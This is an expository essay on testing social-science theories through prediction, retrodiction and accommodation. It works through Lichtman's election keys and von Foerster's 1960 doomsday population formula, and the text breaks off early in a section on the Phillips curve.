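# Prediction and Retrodiction in Social Science: Testing Theories of Unrepeatable History

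## What it means to predict the past, and why history is hard to test

Theories of history and society are meant to explain, for example, why large empires rose along certain frontiers, why wages climbed faster when unemployment was low, and why the great powers have not fought one another directly for decades. Many of these patterns have occurred only once. A chemist who doubts a result can repeat the reaction, but nobody can repeat the twentieth century with one condition changed. Philosophers of history, economists and political scientists have studied this problem, and more recently so have researchers in cliodynamics, a field that models historical change with mathematics.

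Scholars have tried several ways of testing such theories without repetition. They extend a curve and wait to see whether it holds, hold back part of the data, publish a dated forecast, or compare histories that ran separately. They also simulate a single history on a computer, calculate how long a pattern must last before it means anything, compare old guesses with archives that opened later, and put questions about the past to people who do not know the answers. All of these methods depend on distinguishing when an event happened from when the theorist used it, a distinction people blur in everyday speech.

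### Forecast, retrodiction and accommodation

A prediction is a claim that someone derives from a theory before checking it against the evidence that tests it. A forecast is a prediction about the future. A retrodiction is a prediction about the past, made without using the evidence that will test it. Accommodation means building or adjusting a theory to fit facts the theorist already knows.

Historical linguistics has a clear example of retrodiction. Nineteenth-century linguists inferred that the ancestor of the Indo-European languages had a class of consonants that every known descendant had lost, based on the effects those consonants seemed to have left on neighbouring sounds. No known inscription contained them, and the idea did not win wide acceptance. In the twentieth century scholars deciphered Hittite, classed it as Indo-European, and found two of the missing consonants in it. Although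 the claim concerned sounds that people had stopped making thousands of years before, evidence from Hittite could have contradicted it just as easily as next week's weather can contradict a forecast.

To decide whether a theory "predicted" an event, we need to know whether the event had already happened and whether the theorist had already used the evidence.

| | Evidence not yet used | Evidence already used |
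|---|---|---|
| **Event in the future** | Forecast | Cannot occur: no evidence exists yet |
| **Event in the past** | Retrodiction | Accommodation |

An intermediate case arises when a theorist knows a fact but does not use it to build the theory. When Einstein finished general relativity in 1915, astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's laws allow. His theory accounted for the extra drift and had no constant he could have adjusted to match it, so physicists treated the old fact as a serious test. Nearly everything in the study of history is a case of this sort. Anyone who theorises about revolutions knows how the French Revolution ended, and hindsight bias (the feeling that a known outcome was foreseeable all along) makes it hard even for the theorist to say how that knowledge influenced the theory. The usual remedy is held-out data, which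 the theorist sets aside while building the theory and uses only to test it.

### Three meanings of "non-repeatable"

A non-repeatable pattern is one that appears in a single event or historical sequence, which nobody can rerun under the same conditions. These patterns arise in situations that call for rather different tests.

Some events happen only once. A theory of how the First World War broke out has one case to explain, and almost any sufficiently detailed theory can do that. The theory can still be wrong about details nobody has looked up yet, such as what a minister wrote to an ambassador. Researchers therefore have to test it against those details, or treat the event as one member of a class, like wars in general, and accept arguments about whether the members are really alike.

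A single time series gives the theorist more to work with, but a century of annual population figures provides far fewer than a hundred separate tests, because each year's figure is close to the previous year's. The researcher can fit a theory to the early part of the series and test it on the late part, which is a real test, but the series has only one late part to test on.

In other cases the process itself changes while people are studying it. A relation between two quantities may hold for decades and then dissolve, because institutions or expectations have shifted; economists know one version as the Lucas critique, in which people change their behaviour once a government acts on the pattern. Held-out data from the old period cannot detect this. What matters is transfer: whether a formalisation fitted to one period or place still works in another. (A formalisation is a theory written as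 an equation, a program or an explicit rule, so that its implications can be worked out by anyone.)

The philosopher Daniel Little, in *Predictions* (2009), ranks social forecasts by how defensible they are, and his ranking follows these distinctions fairly closely. Short-term projections of stable trends rank highest. Forecasts of singular events rank low. Little's examples are the start of the Great Depression, the Chinese army's crossing of the Yalu into Korea, and the Soviet collapse, none of which experts predicted. He entirely rules out computing a society's total future state from its present state and a set of laws, because societies "are not systems of variables linked by precise laws of transition". A reader fairly replied that practical limits of this kind do not show that such forecasts are impossible in principle, but a forecast that nobody can make in practice cannot be used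 to test a theory.

### Must an explanation be able to predict?

Philosophers argued for decades over whether a good account of a past event should have been able to predict it. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel started the argument in 1942 with his article "The Function of General Laws in History". Little's *Hempel after 70 years* (2012) summarises his thesis that all scientific explanation, in history as much as in physics, derives what it explains from general laws and statements of fact.

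Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, gave the idea its exact form:

> C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (particular conditions)
> L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)
> therefore E (the event)

They require that E follow logically from the premises, that the derivation need the laws, and that the premises be testable and true. Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises. The conditions are the glass tube, the mercury and the hot water. The laws concern how fast heat passes through glass and how much glass and mercury expand. Together, the conditions and laws entail that the glass expands first, so the mercury sinks, and that the mercury then warms and rises.

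They went on to say that a prediction has exactly the same form. The argument explains E if someone supplies the conditions and laws after E has happened, and predicts E if someone derives it from them beforehand. The difference lies in what people know and when. It follows that an explanation is not fully adequate unless someone who had assembled its premises in time could have used them to predict the event.

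Most explanations of historical events fail that standard, as Hempel and Oppenheim recognized. Their example was the autumn of 1946, when cotton prices fell so sharply that the exchanges in New York, New Orleans and Chicago suspended business. Newspapers blamed a large speculator in New Orleans who had begun to sell, after which smaller speculators panicked. This explanation depends on some form of the law of supply and demand and on regularities in how people protect their money. Nobody could state those laws precisely enough, so Hempel and Oppenheim called the explanation incomplete, a sketch that further research might fill in.

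Michael Scriven objected in 1959 that some complete explanations could not have been used to predict what they explain. His best-known example was paresis, a brain disease that only syphilis causes and that few people with syphilis develop. A doctor who learns that a patient with paresis once had syphilis can explain the illness. But if the doctor had found syphilis in the same patient years earlier, the sensible forecast would have been that paresis would not follow.

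Hempel answered that syphilis alone does not explain the paresis, any more than buying a ticket explains why somebody won the Irish sweepstakes. He and Scriven seem to be answering different questions. Syphilis explains why this patient has paresis when people who never caught syphilis do not. Hempel wanted to know why this patient has it when other syphilitics do not, which syphilis does not explain. Historians often give explanations like Scriven's, naming something without which the event could not have happened.

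Scriven's example shows that an explanation can be useless for forecasting and still be testable against past records, a point the dispute tended to pass over. The claim that only syphilis causes paresis supports no useful forecast about a given person with syphilis, but it does support the retrodiction that any paresis patient's medical history should include a syphilis infection. One paresis patient who had never been infected would refute the claim.

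Hempel later gave up half of the symmetry between explanation and prediction. He still held that every adequate explanation is a potential prediction, but conceded that the converse was open to question, since a long run of measurements can justify expecting the next one without explaining it. According to Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, philosophers then largely stopped discussing prediction alongside explanation for about forty years. She proposes treating explanations as tools that help people generate new predictions, without restoring the symmetry. This is a weaker link and probably the right one for history. In statistics, Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, criticizes the assumption in many disciplines that a model with high explanatory power must also predict well, and argues that the two goals lead to different choices throughout model building.

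### Popper's objections and Turchin's reply

Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, argues against the belief that history follows laws that can be used to predict its course.

Trends are not laws. A law states that whenever certain conditions hold, a certain result follows. A trend describes what happened in particular places over a particular period. A region's population may have grown for centuries, but it will keep growing only while the conditions behind the growth persist, and we can't tell from the record of growth how long they will. Popper remarked that a trend of hundreds of years can change within a decade.

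The other argument is that the course of human history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can predict by scientific means what people will come to know, because whoever worked out a future discovery today would already have made it. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history. Popper allowed that one can still test social theories by deriving what should happen under stated conditions, so the argument does not rule out claims such as "if a government holds the price of bread below its cost, bakers will bake less of it."

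Hempel pointed out that astronomy has a version of the same difficulty. Even an eclipse forecast assumes that no unexpected body will disturb the planets before the predicted date. The solar system is isolated enough that astronomers can assume this without thinking about it. Societies are exposed to new inventions, epidemics and one another, so a long-range forecaster has to make many such assumptions at once.

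Peter Turchin, an ecologist who helped to found cliodynamics, accepts much of this. In *Toward Cliodynamics*, Turchin (2011) adds two obstacles to Popper's list. Some prophecies are self-defeating, and chaotic systems magnify tiny measurement errors, which is why meteorologists cannot forecast the weather more than seven to ten days ahead even though they understand the physics of air. But Turchin argues that science mostly uses prediction to test theories. A forecaster assumes a theory is true and uses it to work out what will happen, whereas a scientist testing a theory compares its implications with observations and then judges the theory. Those observations need not lie in the future, as in geology and evolutionary biology, where scientists rarely forecast anything.

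Turchin also describes how historical evidence could test two rival theories. The theorists would choose a past society and a variable whose value nobody knows, where one theory implies that the variable was falling at the time and the other implies that it was rising. They would write down these predictions before historians searched the archives or archaeologists dug for evidence. The finding would count for one theory and against the other, and after many such tests, confidence would move towards the theory that predicts correctly more often. The data must be "out-of-sample", meaning that nobody used them to develop either theory.

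Retrodiction is a good answer to the claim that history cannot be tested, but it does not weaken Popper's case against long-range forecasts. Passing every test against historical records shows that a theory's rules held in past societies. Those results do not carry over if inventions or institutions change the rules. Turchin also suggests that Popper rejected a science of history out of hostility to totalitarian ideology. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether Popper's argument works.

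Cleland's *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science* found that, in practice, researchers seldom reject a hypothesis about a particular past event because a prediction failed, and often accept one without any successful prediction. The predictions are usually too vague to test the hypothesis. Turchin's design avoids this problem only where the theories are formal enough to make conflicting predictions about the direction of something measurable.

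In practice, it is easy to confuse finding a regularity with testing it. Turchin collected every pre-1800 empire he could find that controlled more than a million square kilometres, 65 in all, and observed that over 90 per cent lay in or beside the dry belt that runs from the Sahara to the Gobi. The association is striking, but it describes the cases he collected. To turn it into a retrodiction, someone would have to apply it to cases that he did not use to find it.

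### Why a fit to known facts is weaker evidence

Philosophers disagree about whether predicted data support a hypothesis more than accommodated data do. Ronald Giere held in the 1980s that only predicted data can support a hypothesis, while John Maynard Keynes, in 1921, saw no difference between the two. Most positions now lie between these views, and working scientists behave as if the difference were real. *State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus, 2013) considers a scientist who accommodates a set of data and then pretends to have predicted it. People regard this as dishonest, and one philosopher quoted in the paper compares it to fabricating results. The lie would seem pointless if accommodation carried the same weight as prediction.

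The most useful account of the difference is based on overfitting, which means fitting the noise in the known data as well as the pattern, so that the theory does worse on new data. For example, ten measurements might lie roughly along a straight line, each a little off because of noise. A straight line, with two adjustable numbers, will miss most of the points slightly. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through all ten exactly by bending to follow the noise, but it may be wildly wrong at the eleventh point. John Norton's *Model Selection* explains that giving up simplicity can always improve the fit, and that the remedy for overfitting is to accept a somewhat worse fit from a simpler model.

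Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, propose that accommodation is a defect only when the methods used to accommodate the data fail to guard against overfitting. On this view, it doesn't matter in itself when a theory was written down, and a successful prediction is valuable largely because of what it reveals about the theorist's method. A theorist who had fitted the theory to noise would probably have missed the new data, so a successful prediction is evidence that the theory balances fit against simplicity.

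An accommodated fit can therefore be as good as a predicted one. It is as good when the theory had nothing to adjust, as with Mercury. It may also be as good when the theorist used a method that penalizes each extra adjustable part and stated the size of the penalty in advance. If two theorists both guard properly against overfitting, the one who used all the data may end up with the better theory, because when data are scarce, holding some back leaves less to build the theory with.

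These conditions are hard to meet in the study of history because the adjustable parts are often invisible. A historian who tries forty explanatory factors over a career and publishes the six that worked has fitted a model with far more freedom than the published version shows, and nobody can count the discarded attempts.

### A worked example: the Keys to the White House

Allan Lichtman, a historian at American University in Washington, and Vladimir Keilis-Borok, a Russian geophysicist who worked on earthquake prediction, developed a well-known election rule using the 31 US presidential elections from 1860 to 1980. They looked for what distinguished the elections that the party in the White House won from those it lost. According to the University of Missouri–St. Louis, they started with nearly 200 yes-or-no questions and kept those whose answers differed most between the two groups.

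Flinn (1984), who had worked with Keilis-Borok on earthquakes, describes the original method in *Quantative Prediction of Presidential Elections*. For each question, the two men computed how often the answer was yes when the incumbent party won and how often when it lost. They kept the question if the two shares differed by at least 0.1. The questions they kept gave them a profile of a winning incumbent party. For any election, they then counted the answers that differed from the profile and called this number D. The rule forecast a win if D was lower than in every past defeat and no higher than the highest D in any past victory. It forecast a loss if D was higher than in every past victory and no lower than the lowest D in any past defeat. Otherwise, the result was left undecided.

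The 1981 version had twelve questions. Lichtman later revised the list to thirteen statements with a fixed cutoff. According to Wikipedia's article *The Keys to the White House*, the incumbent party loses if six or more are false. Some statements are matters of record, such as whether the party gained seats in the House of Representatives or whether the economy is in recession. Others call for judgement, such as whether either candidate is charismatic.

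The keys fit every election that Lichtman and Keilis-Borok studied. Kansas City public radio station KCUR (2012) reported that the challenger won every election between 1860 and 1980 in which six or more keys went against the incumbent party. Coin flips would call all 31 elections correctly about once in two billion attempts, so on its face the fit looks like overwhelming evidence.

The keys' perfect fit to 31 past elections is much weaker evidence than it looks, because Lichtman and Keilis-Borok chose the questions after seeing the results. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can form 2¹³ = 8,192 different patterns, and 31 elections can fill at most 31 of them. Counting the false keys reduces the patterns to scores from 0 to 13, and weighting every key equally helps guard against overfitting. But choosing the questions after the fact restored much of the freedom to fit the results. There are roughly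 9 × 10¹⁹ ways to pick thirteen questions from 200. Suppose someone answered all 200 questions for all 31 elections by tossing a coin, and let the majority of each set of thirteen decide the prediction. On average, some forty billion of those sets would match every result. Lichtman and Keilis-Borok did not choose at random, and most of their questions reflect the reasonable idea that voters judge how the country has been governed. The arithmetic shows only that a perfect fit was available whether or not that idea was right. Mind Matters (2024) makes the same objection, that there are too many variables for too few presidents.

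The authors were aware of the danger and tried a stricter test. Flinn reports that they went through the elections in order, each time using the earlier ones to predict the next. The rule got 1908 wrong, left 1912 undecided, and was right about the rest. This is closer to a retrodiction but still not one, because the authors had chosen the questions after looking at all the elections.

The 1980 election is a borderline case. Flinn says that the work dated from early 1979 and had Jimmy Carter losing heavily to Ronald Reagan, with D at 10. The Caltech record of *Pattern recognition applied to presidential elections in the United States, 1860-1980* (1981) shows that Keilis-Borok contributed the paper in August 1981, nine months after Carter had lost. Flinn may well be right, but a prediction published after the event cannot count as a forecast for anyone who did not see it beforehand, so 1980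 belongs with the fitted elections.

The record of actual forecasts made with the keys starts in 1984 and covers eleven elections. Eight of those forecasts were undisputedly correct. The other three are 2000, when Lichtman forecast a win for Al Gore, who won the popular vote but lost the presidency; 2016, when he forecast a win for Donald Trump, who won the presidency but lost the popular vote; and 2024, when he forecast a win for Kamala Harris, who lost both.

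| How to score the forecasts | 2000 | 2016 | 2024 | Correct out of 11 | Chance that a coin does as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the popular vote | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 9 | 3.3% |
| By who became president | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 9 | 3.3% |
| Each year by the rule that helps the keys | Right | Right | Wrong | 10 | 0.6% |
| Each year by the rule that hurts the keys | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 11.3% |

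Descriptions of the keys from before 2016 favour the popular vote as the criterion. INFORMS (2008), the professional society for operations research, uses this criterion and notes that the "winner" by this method did not become president in 1876, 1888 or 2000. American University's *Scholar's "13 Keys" Predict Another Obama Win* (2010) also describes the keys as predicting the popular vote. By the criterion Lichtman used to fit the keys, the forecast that made him famous in 2016 was wrong. Both 2000 and 2016 count as successes only if the criterion changes between them.

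The keys also leave room for judgment by the person scoring them. In 2011 the election forecaster Nate Silver objected that several of them are quite subjective, charisma above all (quoted on the blog IRCPPS, 2011). That year the newspaper columnist Rich Lewis, quoted in The Week's *The science of predicting elections*, scored the keys for 2012, found only seven in Barack Obama's favour, and concluded that the model forecast defeat. Lichtman, using the same thirteen keys, forecast the victory that followed. The scoring of past elections has the same problem, since whoever decided which nineteenth-century candidates had charisma knew which of them had won. Lewis also credited the keys with going "37 for 37", but that total combines some thirty fitted elections with the seven real forecasts then on record.

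A coin toss is a weak standard of comparison in any case. Forecasters are usually judged against a baseline, a simple rule that a theory must beat to show it has forecasting value. The natural baseline here is that the party in the White House wins again. Since 1984 that rule would have been right about the popular vote in seven of eleven elections, while the keys were right in nine. The two differ only where Lichtman forecast a change of party, in 1992, 2008, 2016 and 2020. By the popular vote, the keys were right in three of those four elections, and coin tosses would do at least that well 31 per cent of the time. By who became president, they were right in all four, which coin tosses would match 6 per cent of the time.

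## The 1960 formula that put infinite population in November 2026

World population has only one history, so anyone who finds a pattern in it can do little to test that pattern except extend the curve and wait. Forecasters of American presidential elections can build up a record because the elections happen every four years.

In *Doomsday*, published in the journal *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted an equation to estimates of world population since the time of Christ. The equation gave an infinite number of people late in 2026, and they put the exact day, Friday, 13 November, in the title. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students.

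### Why the curve reaches infinity

Models of population usually start from growth per person, meaning births minus deaths per person per year. If a is that rate and N is the number of people, then

> dN/dt = aN

If a stays constant, the population grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals but never becoming infinite. Biologists often assume instead that a falls as a population grows, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier prey. The simplest version, a = a₀ − a₁N, gives an S-shaped "logistic" curve that levels off at N = a₀/a₁. It fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well.

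Von Foerster and his students thought people might be an exception. Creatures that cannot communicate have to compete with one another, but people form coalitions, and a large enough coalition is like a single player in a game against nature. A bigger population might be better at fending off hazards and raising its own standard of living. So they tentatively let growth per person rise with the number of people:

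> a = a₀N^(1/k)

The data would determine a₀ and k. The case k = 1 is the easiest to follow and very close to what they found. Growth per person is then a₀N, so the whole population grows at the rate

> dN/dt = a₀N²

Now consider 1/N instead of N. By the chain rule,

> d(1/N)/dt = −(1/N²) × dN/dt = −a₀

So 1/N falls by the same amount every year. A positive number that falls in a straight line has to reach zero on some definite date, t₀, and when 1/N is zero, N is infinite. Writing 1/N = a₀(t₀ − t) and turning it upside down gives

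> N = K/(t₀ − t), where K = 1/a₀

This is hyperbolic growth. For other values of k, the same steps applied to N^(−1/k) give N = K/(t₀ − t)^k.

A population that grows this way doubles in about half the time remaining until t₀. With 67 years to go, doubling takes about 34 years. With seven years to go, it takes three and a half. (The authors printed the fraction as 0.445, but their own equation gives 0.50.)

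### Fitting two thousand years

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, covering about a hundred generations up to 1958, and threw out any that seemed to have been copied from one another. They mention in a note that they left 1958 itself out of the calculations. Then they chose t₀, K and k by least squares, the method that makes the sum of the squared misses as small as possible, and got

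> N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula's typical (root mean square) error was about 7 per cent. The estimate of k was uncertain by only 0.009 either way, and the date by 5.5 years.

The formula had only three adjustable numbers for 24 data points, which gave the authors far less freedom than Lichtman and Keilis-Borok had when they picked their questions from a list of nearly 200. Overfitting was therefore a fairly small danger. The bigger problems were that the authors chose this family of curves after looking at the whole record, and that the figures for early centuries were rough guesses.

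The formula's error of 5.5 years either way put doomsday anywhere from 2021 to 2032, so the exact day had no scientific basis. The New York Times reported in 1960 that von Foerster had looked near the middle of that span for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth, according to a *Science* news story excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). November 13 was also his birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen called the choice a joke and pointed to the error bound in the paper's equations.

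### What Charlemagne could have known

The authors also applied their formula to the past. They wrote that Charlemagne, with the equation and the population evidence available to him, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own accuracy at about ten years. The paper does not include the calculations.

Each of these forecasts was made closer to 2026 than the one before, so each had less room for error. The shrinking errors impressed readers and look like a theory converging on the truth, but the improvement is less dramatic when each error is divided by the number of years then remaining until 2026.

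| Forecaster | Approximate year | Years left until 2026.87 | Error in years | Error as a share of the years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlemagne | 800 | 1,227 | 300 | 24% |
| Elizabeth I | 1600 | 427 | 110 | 26% |
| Napoleon | 1810 | 217 | 30 | 14% |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 1960 | 67 | 10 | 15% |

There is some improvement between Elizabeth and Napoleon, and little otherwise.

No doomsday had occurred by 1960, so the authors could only measure the error of each early estimate against the date they got from the full data set. As a fit includes more of that data, its estimate has to approach the full-data estimate, so even a curve with no predictive value would show the same convergence.

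The calculation for Charlemagne assumes that he already had the equation. Von Foerster and his colleagues chose its form knowing how population had grown up to the 1950s, but Charlemagne would have had no reason to prefer it to an exponential. A proper retrodiction would have fitted several kinds of curve to the estimates from before, say, 1800 and compared how well each one predicted the population of 1900 and 1950. The exercise does support the narrower claim that growth was roughly hyperbolic throughout the centuries before 1958, so that early and late data give similar dates. It could not show whether the pattern would last, because none of the periods used included a worldwide fall in birth rates.

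"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" gives another reason for confidence in its forecast, which is that it extrapolates only 4 per cent beyond the last observation, since 69 years is a small fraction of 1,958. Over those 69 years, however, the formula takes the population from under 3 billion to infinity.

### The forecast after 1960

The formula clearly had to break down eventually, since it gives about 60 trillion people on the day before doomsday, with roughly two square metres of land each. Demographers correctly objected at the time that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. But on the formula the doubling time doesn't fall below nine months until about May 2025, when there would already be some 120 billion people, so the objection did not rule out the formula's predictions for the six decades after 1960.

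The public health expert Harold Dorn went further in 1962. He expected the forecast to set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability" (also quoted on Slashdot), but he was wrong. The table compares the formula with the United Nations' current estimates, in billions of people. The third column is a baseline that assumes world population kept growing by a fifth every decade, about as fast as in the 1950s, when it rose from 2.5 to 3.0 billion.

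| Year | The 1960 formula | A fifth more each decade | UN estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 9.0 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years the world had more people than the formula predicted. The formula's figure was about 12 per cent too low in 1975 and 6 per cent too low in 1990. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists papers from those years, including James Serrin's *Is Doomsday on Target?* (1975) and his own *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (1987), both in *Science*. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), says the population fell below the formula's prediction around 1993. On the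 UN's current figures, this happened in about 1995.

The baseline is more accurate than the formula in all four years, though the formula's record is good and commentators have called it remarkably accurate. Someone who in 1960 had ignored two thousand years of data and extended the growth rate of the 1950s would have been 3 per cent out in 1990 and almost exactly right in 2000. A baseline chosen today has the benefit of hindsight, but constant growth is the oldest model of population, and it is the one von Foerster and his students were trying to improve on.

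The formula's growth rate went wrong before its population total did. The theory is about growth per person, and the formula implies a rate of 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 1.9 per cent in 1975, 2.7 per cent in 1990 and 14 per cent in 2020. The real rate was a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s, which is how the population got ahead of the curve. But Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out that growth peaked in that decade, just as the paper came out. By the mid-1970s the two rates were about equal, and from then on the real rate fell while the formula's rose. The extra people already born kept the total above the curve for another twenty years, so the theory still seemed to be doing well when anyone checking the growth rate could have seen, by about 1980, that it was starting to fail.

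The rate fell because people had fewer children. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to Mapping Ignorance. Nater (2026), in *Experts*, reports that two-thirds of people live in countries where fertility is below 2.1 births per woman, the level needed to replace the population. Cohen told Gibbs that the prediction failed because von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

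The equation makes no allowance for a fall in the birth rate, but the last section of "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" discusses one. It proposes a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for population, and calculates that keeping numbers constant would mean cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time, or a little over two children per family. The birth rate did roughly halve, sooner than the paper foresaw.

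At least one reader had a better idea of what would slow population growth. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern (2026) reports finding a letter among von Foerster's papers from a housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had read about doomsday in *Time*. When she wrote it, in November 1960, she was pregnant again in middle age and did not want to be. She argued that overpopulation "would soon be regulated" if women could have only the children they wished for. Her claim was also conditional, and she had no model, but she had identified what was about to change. Von Foerster wrote back that he agreed with her.

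### Refitting the curve

*Science* returned to the paper in October 2026 with a commentary by the economist Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. In a sentence quoted by Slashdot, he took the failure as a warning about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". The best evidence that those circumstances were exceptional comes from someone who thinks the 1960 curve was largely correct.

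In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko refitted the curve to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N, where N is the population, against time, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line. The data followed such a line from about 1700 to 2000, and extending it gives infinite population in 2030, four years after the date predicted in 1960. But before 1700 the population followed a much slower curve, and around 1693 the speed of growth roughly quadrupled. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels. So the hyperbola covers about three hundred years, not the two thousand that von Foerster and his students thought it did. For the time of Christ, their formula gives about 95 million people, while Yakovenko's slower curve gives about 190 million.

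That is a serious problem for the original theory. If cooperation among growing numbers of people produced the pattern, it should not have depended on coal. This dependence is also relevant to Popper's warning that a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Some later writers have treated the hyperbola as closer to a law. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, for instance, presents it as a sign that simple "macrolaws" govern social evolution.

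Yakovenko doesn't expect infinity either. After 2000 the points on his graph bend away from the line, and he adds a term that turns the explosion into a peak:

> N = C/√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

This formula, which he uses for the years near the peak, predicts that the population will reach a maximum of 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. The forecast maximum may already be too low. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, gives a UN figure of about 8.3 billion. Yakovenko used World Bank data, which run slightly lower, and warned that his fit might not apply to the UN's. But the World Bank figure for 2023 was 8.06 billion, and at the recent growth of around 70 million people a year it would also pass his maximum during 2026. The UN's 2024 projections show the population growing until the 2080s, to about 10.3 billion.

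Yakovenko's date of 2030 also depends partly on his assumption that the curve bends in the way his added term describes. Without that term, his hyperbola gives 8.5 billion people for the year 2000, when there were just over 6 billion. The term brings the figure down to 5.9 billion. He says later dates will not work with the term, but they do work without it. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whose results he reports, took the data up to 2000 and fitted curves that reach infinity in 2030, 2040 and 2050 by letting k vary from 0.88 to 1.14. The interactive page *End of the world in 2026?* has a reasonable fit with doomsday around 2100 and k at 1.17. The 1960 error of 5.5 years is much smaller than the range of dates that fit the past data.

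Zaccone and Trachenko (2025) give a still wider range of futures in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*. They describe all 12,000 years with one equation, in which growth per person is proportional to e^(Ky), where y is the population. When K is positive, growth per person speeds up as the population rises, and when K is negative, it slows down. They find that K changed from positive to negative around 1970, possibly because of rising education. If K turned positive again, the population could become infinite as early as 2053. If it stays as it is, there would be about 74 billion people in 2260. If the Earth could support only 2 billion people and this limit took effect today, the population would halve by 2064. These forecasts depend on the future value of K, which the equation doesn't predict. They identified the 1970 change from the data after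 it had happened, so it is an accommodation.

### Projections and forecasts

Von Foerster may never have meant any of it as a prediction. Rocha (2026) argues this in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, a reply to Birchenall. Luis Rocha discussed the 1960 paper with von Foerster in person and calls it tongue-in-cheek. He says von Foerster wanted to show that it is hopeless to model a changing, self-regulating system with a fixed equation, and to persuade people to limit population growth before the planet's limits did.

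Part of this is easy to confirm from the paper, which ends with a plea for deliberate control and has jokes throughout, including an estimate that the first human lived 200 billion years ago. The point about fixed equations is harder to find there. The authors wrote with "considerable confidence" that their principle of "adequate technology", on which people always manage to feed themselves, would hold for at least three more generations. Readers could not easily tell whether the paper was a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick, as MacEachern notes, and von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, never broke character in public. He once sent *Science* a withering answer to a critical letter, and had to rewrite it in a hurry when he learned that the letter was also a joke.

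The kind of claim he made matters more than what he intended. In April 1962 the three authors published a further note in *Science*, *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. Demographers still rely on this distinction. A projection works out what follows from stated assumptions, such as constant birth rates, while a forecast also claims that the assumptions will hold. Official agencies mostly publish projections and leave users to decide whether to believe the assumptions, but most users take the numbers as forecasts.

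The 1960 paper contains both a projection and a forecast. The subtitle is a projection, in which population approaches infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". *Time*'s report listed further conditions, including no nuclear war and an unlimited food supply (Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*). As a projection, the formula is as good now as it was then, because the arithmetic is right and the result was conditional on growth continuing as before. But the paper's statement that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years" is a forecast.

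Because events cannot refute a projection, it cannot show whether the theory behind it is true. But the theory behind the 1960 formula also includes a claim that does not depend on any date, that growth per person rises with the number of people able to communicate. From 1970 to 2020, the population more than doubled and people became far better at communicating. According to the theory, growth per person should also have more than doubled, but it fell by about half.

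One could reply, along Rocha's lines, that this was the self-regulation von Foerster had hoped for. But a theory that growth speeds up unless people decide to slow it down fits either outcome. To make it testable, the authors would have had to say in 1960 when the restraint would begin or what would cause it. They listed measures others had suggested, such as legislation and heavy taxes on families with more than two children, but did not say that any government would adopt them, or when. They expected such control to be "extraordinarily difficult" to establish.

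## The Phillips curve: a historical pattern that passed a test and then broke

A. W. Phillips, an economist at the London School of Economics, could test his curve immediately because he had fitted it to British data up to 1913 and had later data, up to 1957, to compare it with. Von Foerster and his students, who published their population formula two years after Phillips published his curve, had to wait decades to learn whether it would hold.

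The Phillips curve relates unemployment to how fast money wages rise. Later versions use prices instead of wages. The original curve fit the years after 1913 well, and in the 1960s economists drew policy conclusions from curves like it. By 1975 the original curve was off by more than 25 percentage points on British wage growth.

### Fitting the years 1861 to 1913

*The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change* (Phillips, 1958) starts from supply and demand. When unemployment is low, employers bid against one another for workers and wages rise quickly. When unemployment is high, workers still resist wage cuts, so wages fall only slowly. The curve should therefore be steep at low unemployment and nearly flat at high unemployment.

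Phillips expected two other things to affect wages. Wages would rise faster when unemployment was falling than when it was rising, even at the same level of unemployment. The cost of living would matter only when import prices rose very fast, because ordinary pay rises usually cover increases in it. In his example, imports are a fifth of national income, productivity grows by 2 per cent a year and wages grow by 3 per cent. Import prices would then have to rise by more than 13 per cent in a year to make wages rise any faster.

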